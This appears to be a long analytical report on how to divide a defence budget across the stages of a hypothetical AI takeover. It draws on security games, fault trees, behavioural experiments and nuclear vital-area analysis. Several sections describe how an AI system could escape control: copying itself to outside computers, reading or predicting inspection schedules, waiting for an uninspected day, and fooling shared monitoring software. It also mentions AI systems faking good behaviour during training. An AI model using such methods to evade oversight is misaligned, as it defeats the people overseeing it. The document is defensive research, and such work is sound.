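A takeover tree combines the two forms, because the defender has to hold every way through at least one stage. Kovenock and Roberson note that their results also apply with the players' roles reversed, so they can be used to solve the example tree. If a takeover matters equally to both sides and a unit of effort costs the same at every step, the defender should choose one stage at random each time and defend all the ways through it. The probability of choosing a stage is proportional to 1 divided by its number of ways through, which gives about 57% for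 stage 3, 29% for stage 1 and 14% for stage 2. The defender still concentrates on one stage, usually the one with the fewest ways through, but can't always choose the same one.

The result depends on the rule that the higher spender always wins. Kovenock and Roberson contrast this rule with a model by Clark and Konrad in which each side's chance of winning a target is its share of the total spending there. In that model, the attacker attacks every target of a weakest-link network because each extra attempt has some chance of working. Which model fits an AI system depends on whether a small advantage in effort settles the outcome at a step.

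Random choice is also less useful if one side sees the other's spending. Kovenock and Roberson describe models in which the defender designs a network and then protects it, and the attacker responds. For a range of costs, the best design is a star, with every connection running through one hub that gets all the protection. A defender who could rebuild the tree that way would create a required stage with only one way through it. They also describe a model by Powell in which the defender knows which targets are weakest and the attacker doesn't, so heavy protection can reveal the weak points.

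### Airports, aircraft and ports

Several American security agencies have used these methods. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) describes the first major application, software that Los Angeles International Airport began using in August 2007. It randomly chooses when and where police set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals the dog teams patrol, with odds based on the value of each target and the attacker's likely response. The dog patrols alone have about 800 possible assignments, according to Kiekintveld and colleagues. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) explains that attackers can observe the pattern of a selective patrol and plan around it.

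A second program, IRIS, assigns armed air marshals to flights for the Federal Air Marshal Service. When Kiekintveld and colleagues wrote, US airlines flew about 27,000 domestic and more than 2,000 international flights a day, far more than the marshals could cover. By 2011, according to Korzhyk and colleagues, the Transportation Security Administration was testing a third system for possible use at more than 400 airports, and another system was in development to suggest port patrols to the US Coast Guard.

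The evaluations mostly test how quickly a defence can be calculated. Kiekintveld and colleagues generated random games with 20 targets and five guards. The method behind the Los Angeles software took an average of 4.68 minutes to solve one, and theirs took 0.002 seconds. This shows that their method can handle thousands of flights, but the quality of its solutions still depends on the payoffs that officials enter. Korzhyk and colleagues also describe an experiment by Pita and others in which people played the attacker after seeing a limited number of the defender's choices. The defence that did best assumed that people stick to an initial guess about the odds of each choice. An AI system might not make that mistake, so a defence designed to exploit it could do worse than the standard one.

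None of these tests measures whether the patrols prevented attacks. Terrorist attacks on any one airport are so rare that several quiet years would prove little, and an attacker who gives up after watching the patrols leaves no record. The deployments do show that police and air marshals can routinely run random schedules.

### A superhuman attacker

The defender has to know the attacker's payoffs to calculate the best odds for checking each step, while the attacker only has to observe the defender. The calculation is simpler in a takeover if the AI system cares only about success, because its payoffs are then its chances of success at each step. But people may badly underestimate those chances. Suppose the defender estimates the system's chance at an unchecked a2 as 0.6, and so checks a1 on 62.5% of days, but the real chance is 0.9. The system uses a2 and succeeds 56% of the time. An even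 split would have held it to at most 50%, however good it was at either step. A defender who distrusts the estimates can accept slightly worse odds in return for a plan that doesn't rely on them.

Models with several possible attacker types can represent this uncertainty explicitly. Korzhyk and colleagues report that the known exact methods for solving these models were practical only for small games, and that no fast method can guarantee a good approximation unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. Even a large model would include only the attacker types its builders had thought of.

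Airport patrols also rely on the attacker having something to lose. An AI system that expects its developer to retrain or replace it anyway may lose little if caught, and then no coverage short of 100% would deter it. A takeover happens at most once. A random plan that leaves a 0.375 chance of takeover is better than a fixed one that leaves 0.6, but the defender has no later rounds to make up for a bad draw.

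Secrecy is the hardest condition to meet. The table shows how the inspection plans perform if the AI system learns more than the inspection probabilities. The last column assumes that the system can check each day's assignment and wait for a favourable one.

| Plan | Knows only the odds | Knows today's assignment | Knows it and can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always check a1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Check a1 on 50% of days | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
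| Check a1 on 62.5% of days | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 |

If the system knows today's assignment, the random plan is worse than the fixed one. If it can also choose its day, it only needs to wait for one when the inspectors are looking at a2, which happens every two or three days on average under the best random plan. When the system has to act on a given day, randomising is still better as long as the chance that it knows the assignment is below 60%.

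The same 0.75 applies if the system tries a1 and a2 at once and the inspectors stop only the attempt they find. If they respond to any detection by shutting the system down, trying both at once always fails, because one of the two is always under inspection. So how the inspectors respond to a detection can matter as much as where they look.

An AI system that runs on its developer's computers might read a schedule stored there, or predict one that an ordinary program generates from a known starting number. The defender could instead draw the assignment with dice or another physical method, as late as possible, and keep the result off any computer the system can reach. The inspectors would also have to avoid leaving signs that the system could detect before it commits to an attack. Permanent hardening doesn't need this secrecy, because its effect doesn't depend on what the attacker knows.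 If the defender can't keep the assignments secret, it is better to leave the inspection permanently at a1 and spend money on hardening a2.

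## What if the tree is missing a way through, or several steps fail together?

Spending everything on stage 1 of the example tree makes sense if a1 and a2 are the only ways through that stage, getting past one stage doesn't make the AI system more likely to get past the next, and the system has a single attempt at each. A real takeover tree could be wrong about all three assumptions, and correcting them wouldn't always shift the budget in the same direction.

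### A way nobody listed

Suppose there is a probability q that a stage has a way through it that nobody listed. Nobody defends it either, so an AI system can use it freely. If the defender has bought t units of hardening on every listed way, where t is the money spent on the stage divided by the stage price, the attacker's chance of passing the stage is

q + (1 − q) × e^(−t)

Spending lowers e^(−t) but has no effect on q. If q is 0.2 at every stage, a defender who spends 110 on stage 1 leaves the attacker a 0.31 chance of a takeover, compared with 0.135 if the tree were complete. Stage 1 is still the best place to spend the 110, even with hidden ways through.

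A larger budget changes the best division. As the listed ways through stage 1 get harder, the hidden way accounts for more of the remaining chance of getting through, and each further payment removes a smaller share of that chance. Once stage 1 has received about 130, only 27.5% of its remaining chance comes from ways that money can harden, compared with 80% at stage 2, where the defender hasn't spent anything yet. Dividing each share by its stage's price gives 0.005 for both (0.275/55 and 0.8/160), so beyond that point the next unit of money does more good at stage 2. From a total of about 276, some should go to stage 3 as well. If the tree were complete, stages 2 and 3 would never get any money.

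With a budget of 300, the best split is 147 for stage 1, 137 for stage 2 and 16 for stage 3. This leaves the attacker a 0.13 chance, compared with 0.20 if stage 1 gets everything. The switching point doesn't depend very strongly on q:

| Chance of a hidden way, the same at every stage | What stage 1 gets before stage 2 gets anything |
|---|---|
| 0 | the whole budget |
| 0.1 | 165 |
| 0.2 | 130 |
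| 0.4 | 96 |

Omissions do more damage when they make a stage look cheap. The stage price is a sum over the listed ways, so each forgotten way lowers it, and a defender looking for the lowest stage price will tend to find a stage with an incomplete list. If the analyst of the example tree had thought only of the engineered pathogen at stage 2, that stage would seem to cost 20. The defender would spend all 110 on b1 and calculate the attacker's chance as 0.004, when it was really 1.

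People are poor at noticing what a tree leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people why a car might fail to start, using diagrams of possible causes, some of which lacked major branches. The missing causes' share should have gone to the branch for all other problems, but both students and experienced mechanics moved too little of it there. When three main branches were missing, mechanics raised the share for other problems by only about half as much as they should have. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject did better but still didn't correct fully. Defenders have no past AI takeovers to learn from, whereas mechanics have seen many cars that wouldn't start, so a defender's guess at q is probably too low.

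It is easier to list every way through some stages than others. Any new weapon or method of persuasion could add a way through stage 2. Stage 3 depends on keeping computers running, which takes electricity and replacement parts however capable the software is, so physical limits restrict the ways through it. Suppose the defender is certain that c1 is the only way through stage 3, while stages 1 and 2 each still have a 0.2 chance of a hidden way. The defender should then spend everything beyond the first 130 on stage 3, although it has the highest stage price in the tree. A first payment does as much good at stage 2 as at stage 3, but later payments at stage 2 do less and less, while those at stage 3 keep removing the same share.

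The benefit is greatest for large budgets. With 1,000 to spend, this plan lowers the attacker's chance to 0.0036. If every stage had a 0.2 chance of a hidden way, no budget could lower the attacker's chance below 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. But the defender needs good grounds for the certainty. For example, if an AI system could force technicians to keep working, it wouldn't need c1, and that possibility has the same effect as a hidden way through stage 3.

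### Defences that fail together

The figure of 0.008 assumes that the three stages fail independently. Suppose instead that half of each 0.2 comes from one shared cause. There is a 0.1 chance that the AI system is much more capable than its developers believe, in which case it passes every stage. Otherwise it has about a 0.11 chance at each stage, which keeps the total for each at 0.2. The chance of passing all three is then

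0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³ ≈ 0.10

This is more than twelve times the earlier figure, even though each stage looks as strong as before when tested separately. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about alignment techniques, methods for getting AI systems to behave as people intend. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance that all ten fail is 10%, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

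They then check seven techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train AI systems. These use human ratings of a system's answers, ratings from another AI system, or supervision by a weaker one. All three could fail under five of the conditions, including capability that grows too far or too suddenly for the technique, and a system that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. Two other techniques complement each other much better: debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which finds and alters a system's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty. The only condition that clearly defeats both is a system that draws the wrong lessons from its safety training.

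Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails for different reasons than the others over a more reliable one that fails along with them. They call their analysis exploratory, and a table of mostly yes-or-no entries can't show how much of the risk is shared.

A shared cause of failure changes the best division of the defender's budget if it defeats the defences at some stages and not at others. If an AI system is so capable that nothing in the tree would stop it, the takeover succeeds however the defender spent the money. The defender should therefore plan for the other cases, and the best division stays the same.

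Suppose the defences at stages 1 and 2 both rely on the same monitoring software, so an AI system that can fool it at one stage can fool it at the other. Each of the three stages still has a 0.2 chance of an unguarded way through, but at stages 1 and 2 this is now a single event. Stage 2 should then get nothing at any budget, because money there stops working exactly when money at stage 1 does, and it buys less. Stage 3 should be funded second, starting at a budget of about 146, despite its higher price. With a budget of 300, stage 1 should get 159 and stage 3 should get 141, which leaves the attacker a 0.15 chance of success. The split that was best when the stages failed separately would leave a 0.21 chance.

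### Multiplying the stages together

In the example with the shared cause, the attacker has a 0.2 chance at any stage considered separately. But an AI system that has passed one stage is more likely to be highly capable, so its chance at the next rises to 0.56. After two stages, its chance at the third is 0.91. Multiplying 0.2 by itself three times ignores these updates and so understates the chance of passing all three stages.

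Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on an online reference site, treats this as one of several errors that make forecasts too low when people multiply the probabilities of successive stages. Its main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

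The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose argument the article presents, also blames forecasters for overlooking alternative ways to reach a stage and for choosing probabilities near the middle of the range. Multiplying enough middling probabilities makes anything look unlikely. He recommends not using the method at all.

One of his targets was a blogger's estimate of the odds that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the blogger, jefftk (2016), replied that each of his estimates already assumed success at the earlier steps, and that he knew of only one plausible path to revival. He added that businesses routinely predict sales this way, by estimating how many customers will get through each step of a purchase. That comparison is limited, since businesses can count their customers at each step.

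The same argument continues over AI. A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower humanity. At one stage, he gave a 60% chance that people would catch AI systems attempting something dangerous and shut them down. He defended the method by saying he had conditioned each stage on the ones before. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replies that he still relied on general uncertainty about each stage and left out other routes to disaster, such as people misusing an AI system that obeys them.

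The same essay shows that dividing a question into steps can also make a disaster look too likely. If someone gives humanity a cautious-sounding 99% chance of surviving each of the next hundred years, the chance of disaster over the century comes to 63%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the general form of this error, in which listing many alternative routes to an outcome inflates its estimated probability.

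Careful use of the method can avoid some of these errors. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* also multiplies a chain of steps, but its authors agree that the steps are strongly correlated. They gave the necessary growth in chip production a 46% chance, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded, and said they would have put it much lower without that assumption.

Much of this dispute is about how worried to be, and so how large the budget should be. Assigning middling probabilities to every stage can make a takeover look ten times less likely than it is, but this doesn't change how the budget should be divided among the stages, as long as each payment removes the same share of whatever chance remains. Mistakes about the shape of the tree do change the division. Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place.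 A defender who had spent money on holding the sixth stage would have wasted it. Adding stages to a tree is therefore risky, because the defender looks for the cheapest stage to hold, and a takeover may turn out not to require that stage.

Listing alternatives in too much detail has the opposite effect. Suppose the analyst splits a1, copying to outside computers, into five versions and prices each at 30, although one measure would harden them all. The price of stage 1 rises from 55 to 175, so stage 2, at 160, wrongly looks cheaper to defend.

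### Attackers who keep trying

The previous calculations gave the attacker at most one attempt at each way through a stage. If it can make n independent attempts at a step hardened to a chance of e^(−t), the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − e^(−t))ⁿ

Spending 110 on stage 1 lowers the attacker's chance of success there to 0.135 per attempt, but an attacker with ten attempts still has a 0.77 chance of succeeding at least once. The defender would have to spend 233 to lower that chance to 0.135.

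Repeated attempts, unlike hidden ways through, are a reason to concentrate the money. The first money spent on a stage has almost no effect against many attempts, because an AI system with even a 0.5 chance per attempt is almost certain to succeed within ten, so only a stage that gets a lot of money becomes a real obstacle. If the AI system can make ten attempts at each stage and keep what it has gained, dividing a budget of 300 equally among the three stages leaves a 0.83 chance of a takeover, while spending it all on stage 1 leaves a 0.04 chance. But if a failure at any stage sends the AI system back to the beginning, the division that is best against one attempt is also best against ten.

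Attempts are less useful to the attacker if failure has consequences. Suppose the attacker can go on trying until it succeeds or people catch it and remove it. If p is its chance at each attempt and d is the chance that a failure leads to its removal, it eventually succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

With p at 0.135, this gives 0.135 if every failure leads to removal, 0.24 if half do and 0.61 if a tenth do. Raising d from 0.1 to 0.5 does as much good as spending another 82 on hardening stage 1, and better detection may help at the other stages too. A defender should therefore compare the cost of investigating failures properly with the cost of making failures more likely. Bentham's Bulldog's 60% estimate that people would shut AI systems down is a guess about this kind of response, but it covers the whole period before such systems reach their full capability, not each failure.

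A failed attempt can also stop the method from working again. *k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) notes that an attack through an unknown software flaw works only until someone discloses and fixes the flaw. If defenders learn from each failure, ten attempts by the same method aren't independent, and the formula overstates the attacker's chance. But an attacker with time for many attempts also has time to look for hidden ways, which raises q and favours spreading the money.

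### Planning for the worst tree or the average one

All the plans above that use q average over the possible trees, weighting each by its probability. Wang and colleagues instead assume that nobody can measure how likely an unknown flaw is. They count how many different unknown flaws an attacker would need to reach a target, and prefer the network with the higher count.

In the first example, two computers run the same remote-login program, and neither has a known flaw. With the default settings, an attacker who finds one new flaw in that program can use it to enter the first computer and then the second. If the defender restricts who may connect to the first computer, the attacker needs two new flaws. An analysis based on known flaws would rate the two settings as equally safe. In another example, the attacker can enter through any of three web servers, all running the same software. Giving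 each server different software doesn't raise the number of new flaws needed, because the attacker has to break into only one server.

The same count of hidden ways the attacker needs can be used for a takeover tree. If the defender closes every listed way through stage 1, the attacker needs one hidden way. If the defender closes stage 2 as well, the attacker needs two, unless the same trick works at both. The count therefore rises when the defender closes more stages whose defences have different weaknesses, but not when the defender spends more on a stage that is already closed. Even closing all three stages might not be enough, since Wang and colleagues report that Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked industrial control systems, used four previously unknown flaws.

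Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues, in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, note that computing the exact count is intractable and that the method needs a complete attack graph. The method covers unknown flaws in the programs on the graph, but not a route through something missing from it.

Game theorists have a general version of this approach. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) defines a robust player as one who chooses the action with the best worst-case payoff. In the example tree, suppose the defender has 110 and believes that at most one stage has a hidden way through, but doesn't know which. The robust plan buys the same number of units at every stage, spending 15 on stage 1, 42 on stage 2 and 53 on stage 3. The table gives the attacker's chance of success under this plan and under the plan that concentrates on stage 1.

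| Plan | Complete tree | Hidden way at stage 1 | Hidden way at stage 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on stage 1 | 0.135 | 1 | 0.135 |
| Equal units at every stage | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The robust plan is much better than spending the whole budget on stage 1 if the missing way through is at stage 1, and much worse otherwise. Suppose there is a 20% chance that stage 1 has a hidden way through, and the rest of the tree is complete. The attacker's average chance of success is then 0.31 if the whole budget goes to stage 1 and 0.48 under the robust plan. The robust plan gives the attacker a lower average chance only if the chance of a hidden way through at stage 1 is above 43%.

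Robust plans needn't be much harder to calculate. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) covers games in which the defender commits to a plan first and the two sides then act in sequence. When the defender knows only a range for each of the attacker's payoffs, the program for finding a robust plan grows no faster with the size of the game than the program for known payoffs.

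Published work on averaging is also well developed. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) describes a single-defender method by Yin and Tambe that can average over a list of attacker types, a continuous range of them, or both. The paper itself covers several defenders, as there would be if companies and governments shared the defence against a takeover. It finds that the worst case isn't well defined there, because an attack that is bad for one defender may not harm another. It therefore models the uncertainty with probabilities, and shows that the resulting solutions stay valid after small errors in the figures.

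A worst-case plan also depends on which trees the defender considers plausible. If every stage might have a hidden way through at once, the attacker's worst-case chance of success is 1 whatever the defender buys, so the method can't choose between plans. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem for a network whose owner assumes that every computer already has an insider working for the attacker. They call this assumption the safest and the least helpful, because it leaves nothing to be done.

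## Do people given a defence budget concentrate it on the shared steps?

The plans so far assume a defender who calculates correctly. In a real company or government, people divide the budget by judging for themselves how much safer each payment makes them. Psychologists and economists have found that in such judgements people consistently treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. This error leads a defender to put some money on every step.

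### Why misjudged odds spread the money

The economist Drazen Prelec proposed a formula for the error in 1998. A person who faces a true probability p behaves as if it were

w(p) = e^(−(−ln p)^α)

α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the person sees every probability correctly, and the distortion grows as α falls. Abdallah and colleagues, who proved the theorem about spending everything on the smallest cut, put this formula into the same model. The attacker succeeds at a step with x units of hardening with probability e^(−x), but the biased defender sees that probability as e^(−x^α). For α = 0.5 the two probabilities compare as follows.

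| Units of hardening on a step | Attacker's true chance | Chance the defender sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The first tenth of a unit spent on a step seems to the defender to remove 27% of the attacker's chance of success there, but it actually removes about 10%. A fourth unit spent on a step seems to remove less than a quarter of the remaining chance, but it actually removes 63%. The defender therefore moves money from well-hardened steps to untouched ones.

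In a small network analysed by Abdallah and colleagues, the attacker crosses one shared line, takes either of two side paths with two lines each, and crosses a second shared line to reach the target. An unbiased defender spends everything on the shared lines, because protecting both side paths costs twice as much. A defender with α = 0.5 divides the budget so that the last payment on a shared line seems twice as effective as the last payment on a side line. This puts a third of the budget on each shared line and a twelfth on each of the four side lines.

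The attacker then faces only five-sixths of the budget, because the other sixth is on the side path it doesn't take. With a budget of 5, its chance of success is about 0.0155, compared with 0.0067 under the best plan. The ratio between the two grows with the budget, and at a budget of 10 it is more than five.

In the example tree, a defender with α = 0.5 would choose the split of 110 that is best if returns follow this curve, putting 68 into stage 1, 23 into stage 2 and 19 into stage 3. With exponential returns, that split gives the attacker a 0.23 chance of success instead of 0.135.

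### Students with 24 units to spend

*Network defense and behavioral biases* (Woods, Abdallah and colleagues, 2021) tested the prediction on 91 students at Purdue University and analysed the results of 87. Each student had 24 units to divide among the lines of a network. A computer attacker saw the division and took the weakest path. A table in the instructions showed how likely any number of units was to stop an attack on a line. The students played ten rounds on each of five networks and learned after each round whether their defence had held. The researchers then picked one round per network at random and paid the student about $4.30 if the defence had held in that round.

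| Network | Best plan for an unbiased defender | What the students did |
|---|---|---|
| Red: two side paths, then one shared line | all 24 on the shared line | 26% did this |
| Orange: the same, but each unit stops fewer attacks | all 24 on the shared line | 16% did this |
| Yellow: the same, but the first units on any line are unusually effective | about 16 on the shared line and 2 on each other line | 14% put all 24 on the shared line |
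| Blue: two paths with a cross-link between them | nothing on the cross-link | about a third did this, and 46% averaged more than one unit there |
| Green: one path of five lines, one of two | 12 on each path | 20% did this, and over half favoured the longer path |

Allocation mistakes in these networks substantially raised the attacker's chance of success. In the red network, that chance is 27% with 24 units on the shared line and 45% with an even split over all five lines.

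Prelec's formula explains only part of the result. About 40% of the students put less on the shared line than the formula predicts even for a very strong bias. In the green network, the formula predicts that people will favour the short path, but most did the opposite.

Woods and colleagues also measured each student's α by having the student attack a network instead of defending one. In one choice, the first path had two lines with success rates of 42% and 41%, and the second had lines at 6% and 100%. The first path is more likely to succeed, at 17% against 6%, but anyone with an α below about 0.6 prefers the second. A fifth of the students scored 0.95 or higher, and a fifth scored below 0.64.

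Students with a higher α put more on the shared line in the red and orange networks, but the correlations were weak (0.26 and 0.23). They also wasted less on the cross-link in the blue network, where α should make no difference. Woods and colleagues suspect that their measure partly picks up general reasoning ability. A second measure of α, based on choices between lotteries, didn't correlate significantly with the first, which is another reason to be cautious about the first measure.

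Two other habits explain more of the students' behaviour. One is naive diversification, dividing money evenly among the options on offer, which economists first described in people's choices of retirement funds. Students who wasted more on the cross-link also put less on the shared line in all three networks that had one. The other is a preference about when to stop the attacker. Some students tried to do so as early as possible and others saved their units for the last lines, although the computer revealed the whole outcome at once. The shared line came last in these networks, so students who preferred to stop the attacker early put less money on it. The same preference would do less harm in the example tree, because the stage that is cheapest to harden is also the one the AI system probably has to pass first.

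Naive diversification does more damage there than misjudged odds. Dividing 110 evenly among the seven steps gives the attacker a 0.42 chance of success, compared with 0.23 against the defender with α = 0.5. An even split also makes the budget depend on how the analyst draws the tree. Stage 2 gets four-sevenths of the money because it has four of the seven steps, and it would get more if the analyst listed more kinds of weapon. A defender inclined to split evenly does better with a list of the three stages.

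*MORSHED* (Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) reports similar figures from 145 students, who also had 24 units and ten rounds per network. In one network, 27% put all their units on the single shared line, and in another, 29% put nothing on a useless cross-link. The average amount on the shared line rose by about one unit over the ten rounds, so practice helped only a little. One reason may be that ten wins and losses are little evidence of which plan is better if the best plan fails more than a quarter of the time and an even split fails less than half the time.

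The same paper compares ways of spending a defence budget in five larger networks, modelled on systems such as an online shop and an industrial control system. One method divides the money equally among all the lines an attacker could use, and another spends it on the smallest cut. The attacker's chance of success was 1.5 to 3.1 times as high under equal division. In the industrial control system, for example, it was 0.110 instead of 0.035. These are calculations on models, but many students chose something close to the even split.

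### Contests over a weakest link

In the experiments described so far, a computer played the attacker. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, had 96 Purdue undergraduates play both sides. The defender had to hold all four targets. The students played 20 rounds with a small prize for the attacker and 20 with a larger one, changing roles halfway through each set and meeting a new opponent every round. The instructions called the targets boxes and didn't mention attack or defence.

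The defender earned 200 tokens for holding all four boxes, and the attacker earned 40 or 80 for winning at least one. Both sides lost whatever they spent, and neither could spend more than its own prize. The researchers compared the two rules from the contest models described earlier. Under the auction rule, the higher spender wins the box, and under the lottery rule, each side's chance of winning it is its share of the spending there.

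| | Auction rule | Lottery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, in theory | attacks one box at random, or none | attacks all four boxes equally |
| Attackers in the laboratory | attacked at most one box | attacked at most one box more than half the time, and all four less than a quarter of the time |
| Defender, in theory | covers all four with unpredictable amounts, or none | covers all four equally, or sometimes none |
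| Defenders in the laboratory | covered all four | spread their choices over the whole range of possible spending |

The attackers followed the theory closely under the auction rule and departed from it under the lottery rule. Kovenock and colleagues suggest this is because a player who needs only one success finds it natural to put everything into one attempt. Doing so was a mistake under the lottery rule. With the smaller prize, the theory has the defender spend about 16 tokens on each box and the attacker about 3. Against that defence, an attacker who spends 3 on every box wins at least one of them 52% of the time, compared with 44% for an attacker who puts the same total on a single box.

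Both sides overspent on average under both rules, as people commonly do in such experiments. But the students responded sensibly when the attacker's prize doubled. Attackers spent more and won more often, and defenders spent less.

A defender shouldn't expect an AI system to concentrate on one way through a stage as the student attackers did. A system that can calculate would try every way through whenever extra attempts add to its chances.

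### Several defenders

No single body controls every step of a takeover tree. In the example, an AI developer could harden stage 1, governments would be responsible for most of stage 2, and electricity companies might have most influence over stage 3. If each had a third of the budget of 110 and spent it on its own stage, the attacker's chance of success would be 0.34 instead of 0.135.

Abdallah and colleagues show how large such a loss can become. In their network, each defender owns one asset in a chain, and an attacker must capture each asset to reach the next. Money spent on the first line protects every asset, so a single planner would spend the whole budget there. But if every defender spends only on the line leading to its own asset, none can do better by changing plans alone. An unbiased owner further down the chain is indifferent, since a unit spent on the first line protects its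 asset just as well as a unit spent on its own line. A biased owner strictly prefers its own line, because nothing has been spent there yet.

Suppose ten defenders in this chain have a total budget of 5, the first asset is worth 10, and the other nine are worth 1 in total. The planner's expected loss is 0.07, and the separate defenders' is 6.2, or 83 times as much. Abdallah and colleagues prove that with a total budget of B the ratio can never exceed e^B, which is 148 here, and that long enough chains come arbitrarily close to that limit.

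In another of their networks, two biased defenders can settle into either of two stable ways of dividing their money, depending only on where they start. The first defender's expected loss is about seven times as high under one division as under the other, while the second defender's is about half as high. Neither can reach the division it prefers by acting alone.

Bias can also help a neighbour. In one example, the first defender has a budget of 5 and the second, whose asset lies behind the first's, has 20. If both are unbiased, the second defender spends everything on the last line, which doesn't protect the first. If the second has an α of 0.6, it spreads some money over earlier lines, giving the first defender protection it couldn't afford, and the total expected loss falls from 16.42 to 1.13. In a case study of a solar generator and a charging station for electric vehicles, where the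 two defenders have equal budgets, bias makes the outcome worse. Without it, the separate defenders do as well as a single planner.

Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues modelled two defenders of an industrial control system. Defending it jointly instead of separately cut the total loss by 25% when both had an α of 0.4, and by 10% when both had an α of 0.8.

In all these models, each defender must spend its whole fixed budget, so defenders can misplace money but, unlike real defenders, can't hold it back. Suppose ten countries would each lose 100 in a takeover, and any of them can pay to harden stage 1, where the stage price is 55. Together they would lose 1,000, so it is worth spending about 160 in total to cut the attacker's chance to 0.055. But each country counts only its own loss of 100. Once total spending reaches 33, another unit of money saves any one country less than it costs, so nobody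 adds more and the attacker's chance stays at 0.55. A country does even better if the others have already paid the 33, because it can then spend nothing. Economists call this free-riding, and it is a particular problem for shared stages because hardening them benefits everyone, whoever pays.

### From students to governments

Woods and colleagues argue that their results matter for professionals too. They cite Guillaume Fréchette's survey of 13 experiments comparing students with professionals in various fields, only one of which found that the professionals were closer to standard economic theory. Mersinas and colleagues found that security professionals calculated expected values better than students but were still swayed by how a question was framed. Woods and colleagues add that an expert may have to justify a decision to managers who share the common biases, and that even a small bias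 is harmful when the possible losses are large.

Other features of the experiments limit how far the results apply to governments. A student risked a few dollars on a network of five to seven lines and usually finished everything in under an hour, whereas a government has months, analysts and software that can find the smallest cut. Engineering students came closer to the best plan than others in three of the five networks, which suggests that technical training helps. But the students saw the complete network and the exact odds and had ten rounds of practice, and no government would have any of these for an AI takeover.

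In the laboratory, spending money off the shared line is clearly an error, because the experimenters built the network and know the right answer. The exception is the yellow network, where the best plan puts about a third of the money elsewhere. Students whose measured α was 0.9 or higher correctly moved money off the shared line there, and the others didn't change their plans significantly. A real defender may spread money because of a bias or because the tree probably has hidden ways through, and the budget looks the same in both cases. Auditors could tell the difference by asking for the reason behind each sum. A defender worried about hidden ways through should be able to name the stage that might have one, and the amount spent elsewhere should depend on how likely that is, not on how many steps someone listed.

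## Where has protection been chosen by minimal sets, and what came of it?

The students had to judge by eye where to put their units, but since the 1970s engineers at nuclear power plants have been able to calculate where to put protection. US regulations require a plant to keep the equipment that prevents a radioactive release inside vital areas, which are rooms or buildings with extra barriers, alarms and access controls. Fault trees can show which rooms must be vital areas. Researchers also looked for the bottleneck in the trade in goods advertised by spam email. Companies then attacked the trade at that point, and the sellers looked for ways around the attack.

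### From acts of sabotage to rooms

A nuclear plant has several systems for each safety task, so that one breakdown doesn't cause an accident. The first US guideline on vital areas covered essentially all of this equipment. In 1979, Varnado and Ortiz of Sandia, a US government laboratory, warned in *Fault Tree Analysis for Vital Area Identification* that guarding every area containing this equipment would be expensive and would interfere with running the plant. They proposed using a fault tree to find the areas that need guarding.

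Their idea is still the core of Sandia's later guidance for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US plants. Varnado and Whitehead (2008), in *Vital Area Identification for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Nuclear Power Reactor Licensees*, set out nine steps:

1. List the plant's stocks of radioactive material, mainly the reactor core and the pool of spent fuel.
2. Check whether a saboteur could scatter each stock directly, for example with explosives.
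3. List the acts that could cause a release indirectly, such as breaking a cooling pipe, and the safety systems that would respond.
4. Build a sabotage fault tree from these acts and systems.
5. Remove any act that is beyond the attackers the plant has to plan for.
6. Replace each remaining act with the places where a saboteur could carry it out.
7. Solve the tree for its target sets, the smallest combinations of places a saboteur has to enter.
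8. Solve the dual tree for the candidate vital area sets, the smallest combinations of places whose protection prevents all the sabotage in the tree.
9. Choose one of these sets and protect it.

Target sets correspond to routes and candidate vital area sets to blocking sets, except that they are made up of rooms instead of steps. Varnado and Whitehead also call the blocking sets prevention sets. They cite a 1995 conference paper by Worrell and Blanchard on "top event prevention analysis", which uses a plant's safety models in this way.

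Plants' analyses of their own accident risks already supply most of the tree. The sabotage analysts keep the logic of those models and discard the probabilities. They also restore events that safety engineers leave out as too unlikely, such as the rupture of a large tank, since a saboteur with explosives could cause one. The software has to list every combination of places, with no cut-off for improbable ones, which avoids the truncation Stack and Francis warned about.

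#### Two generators

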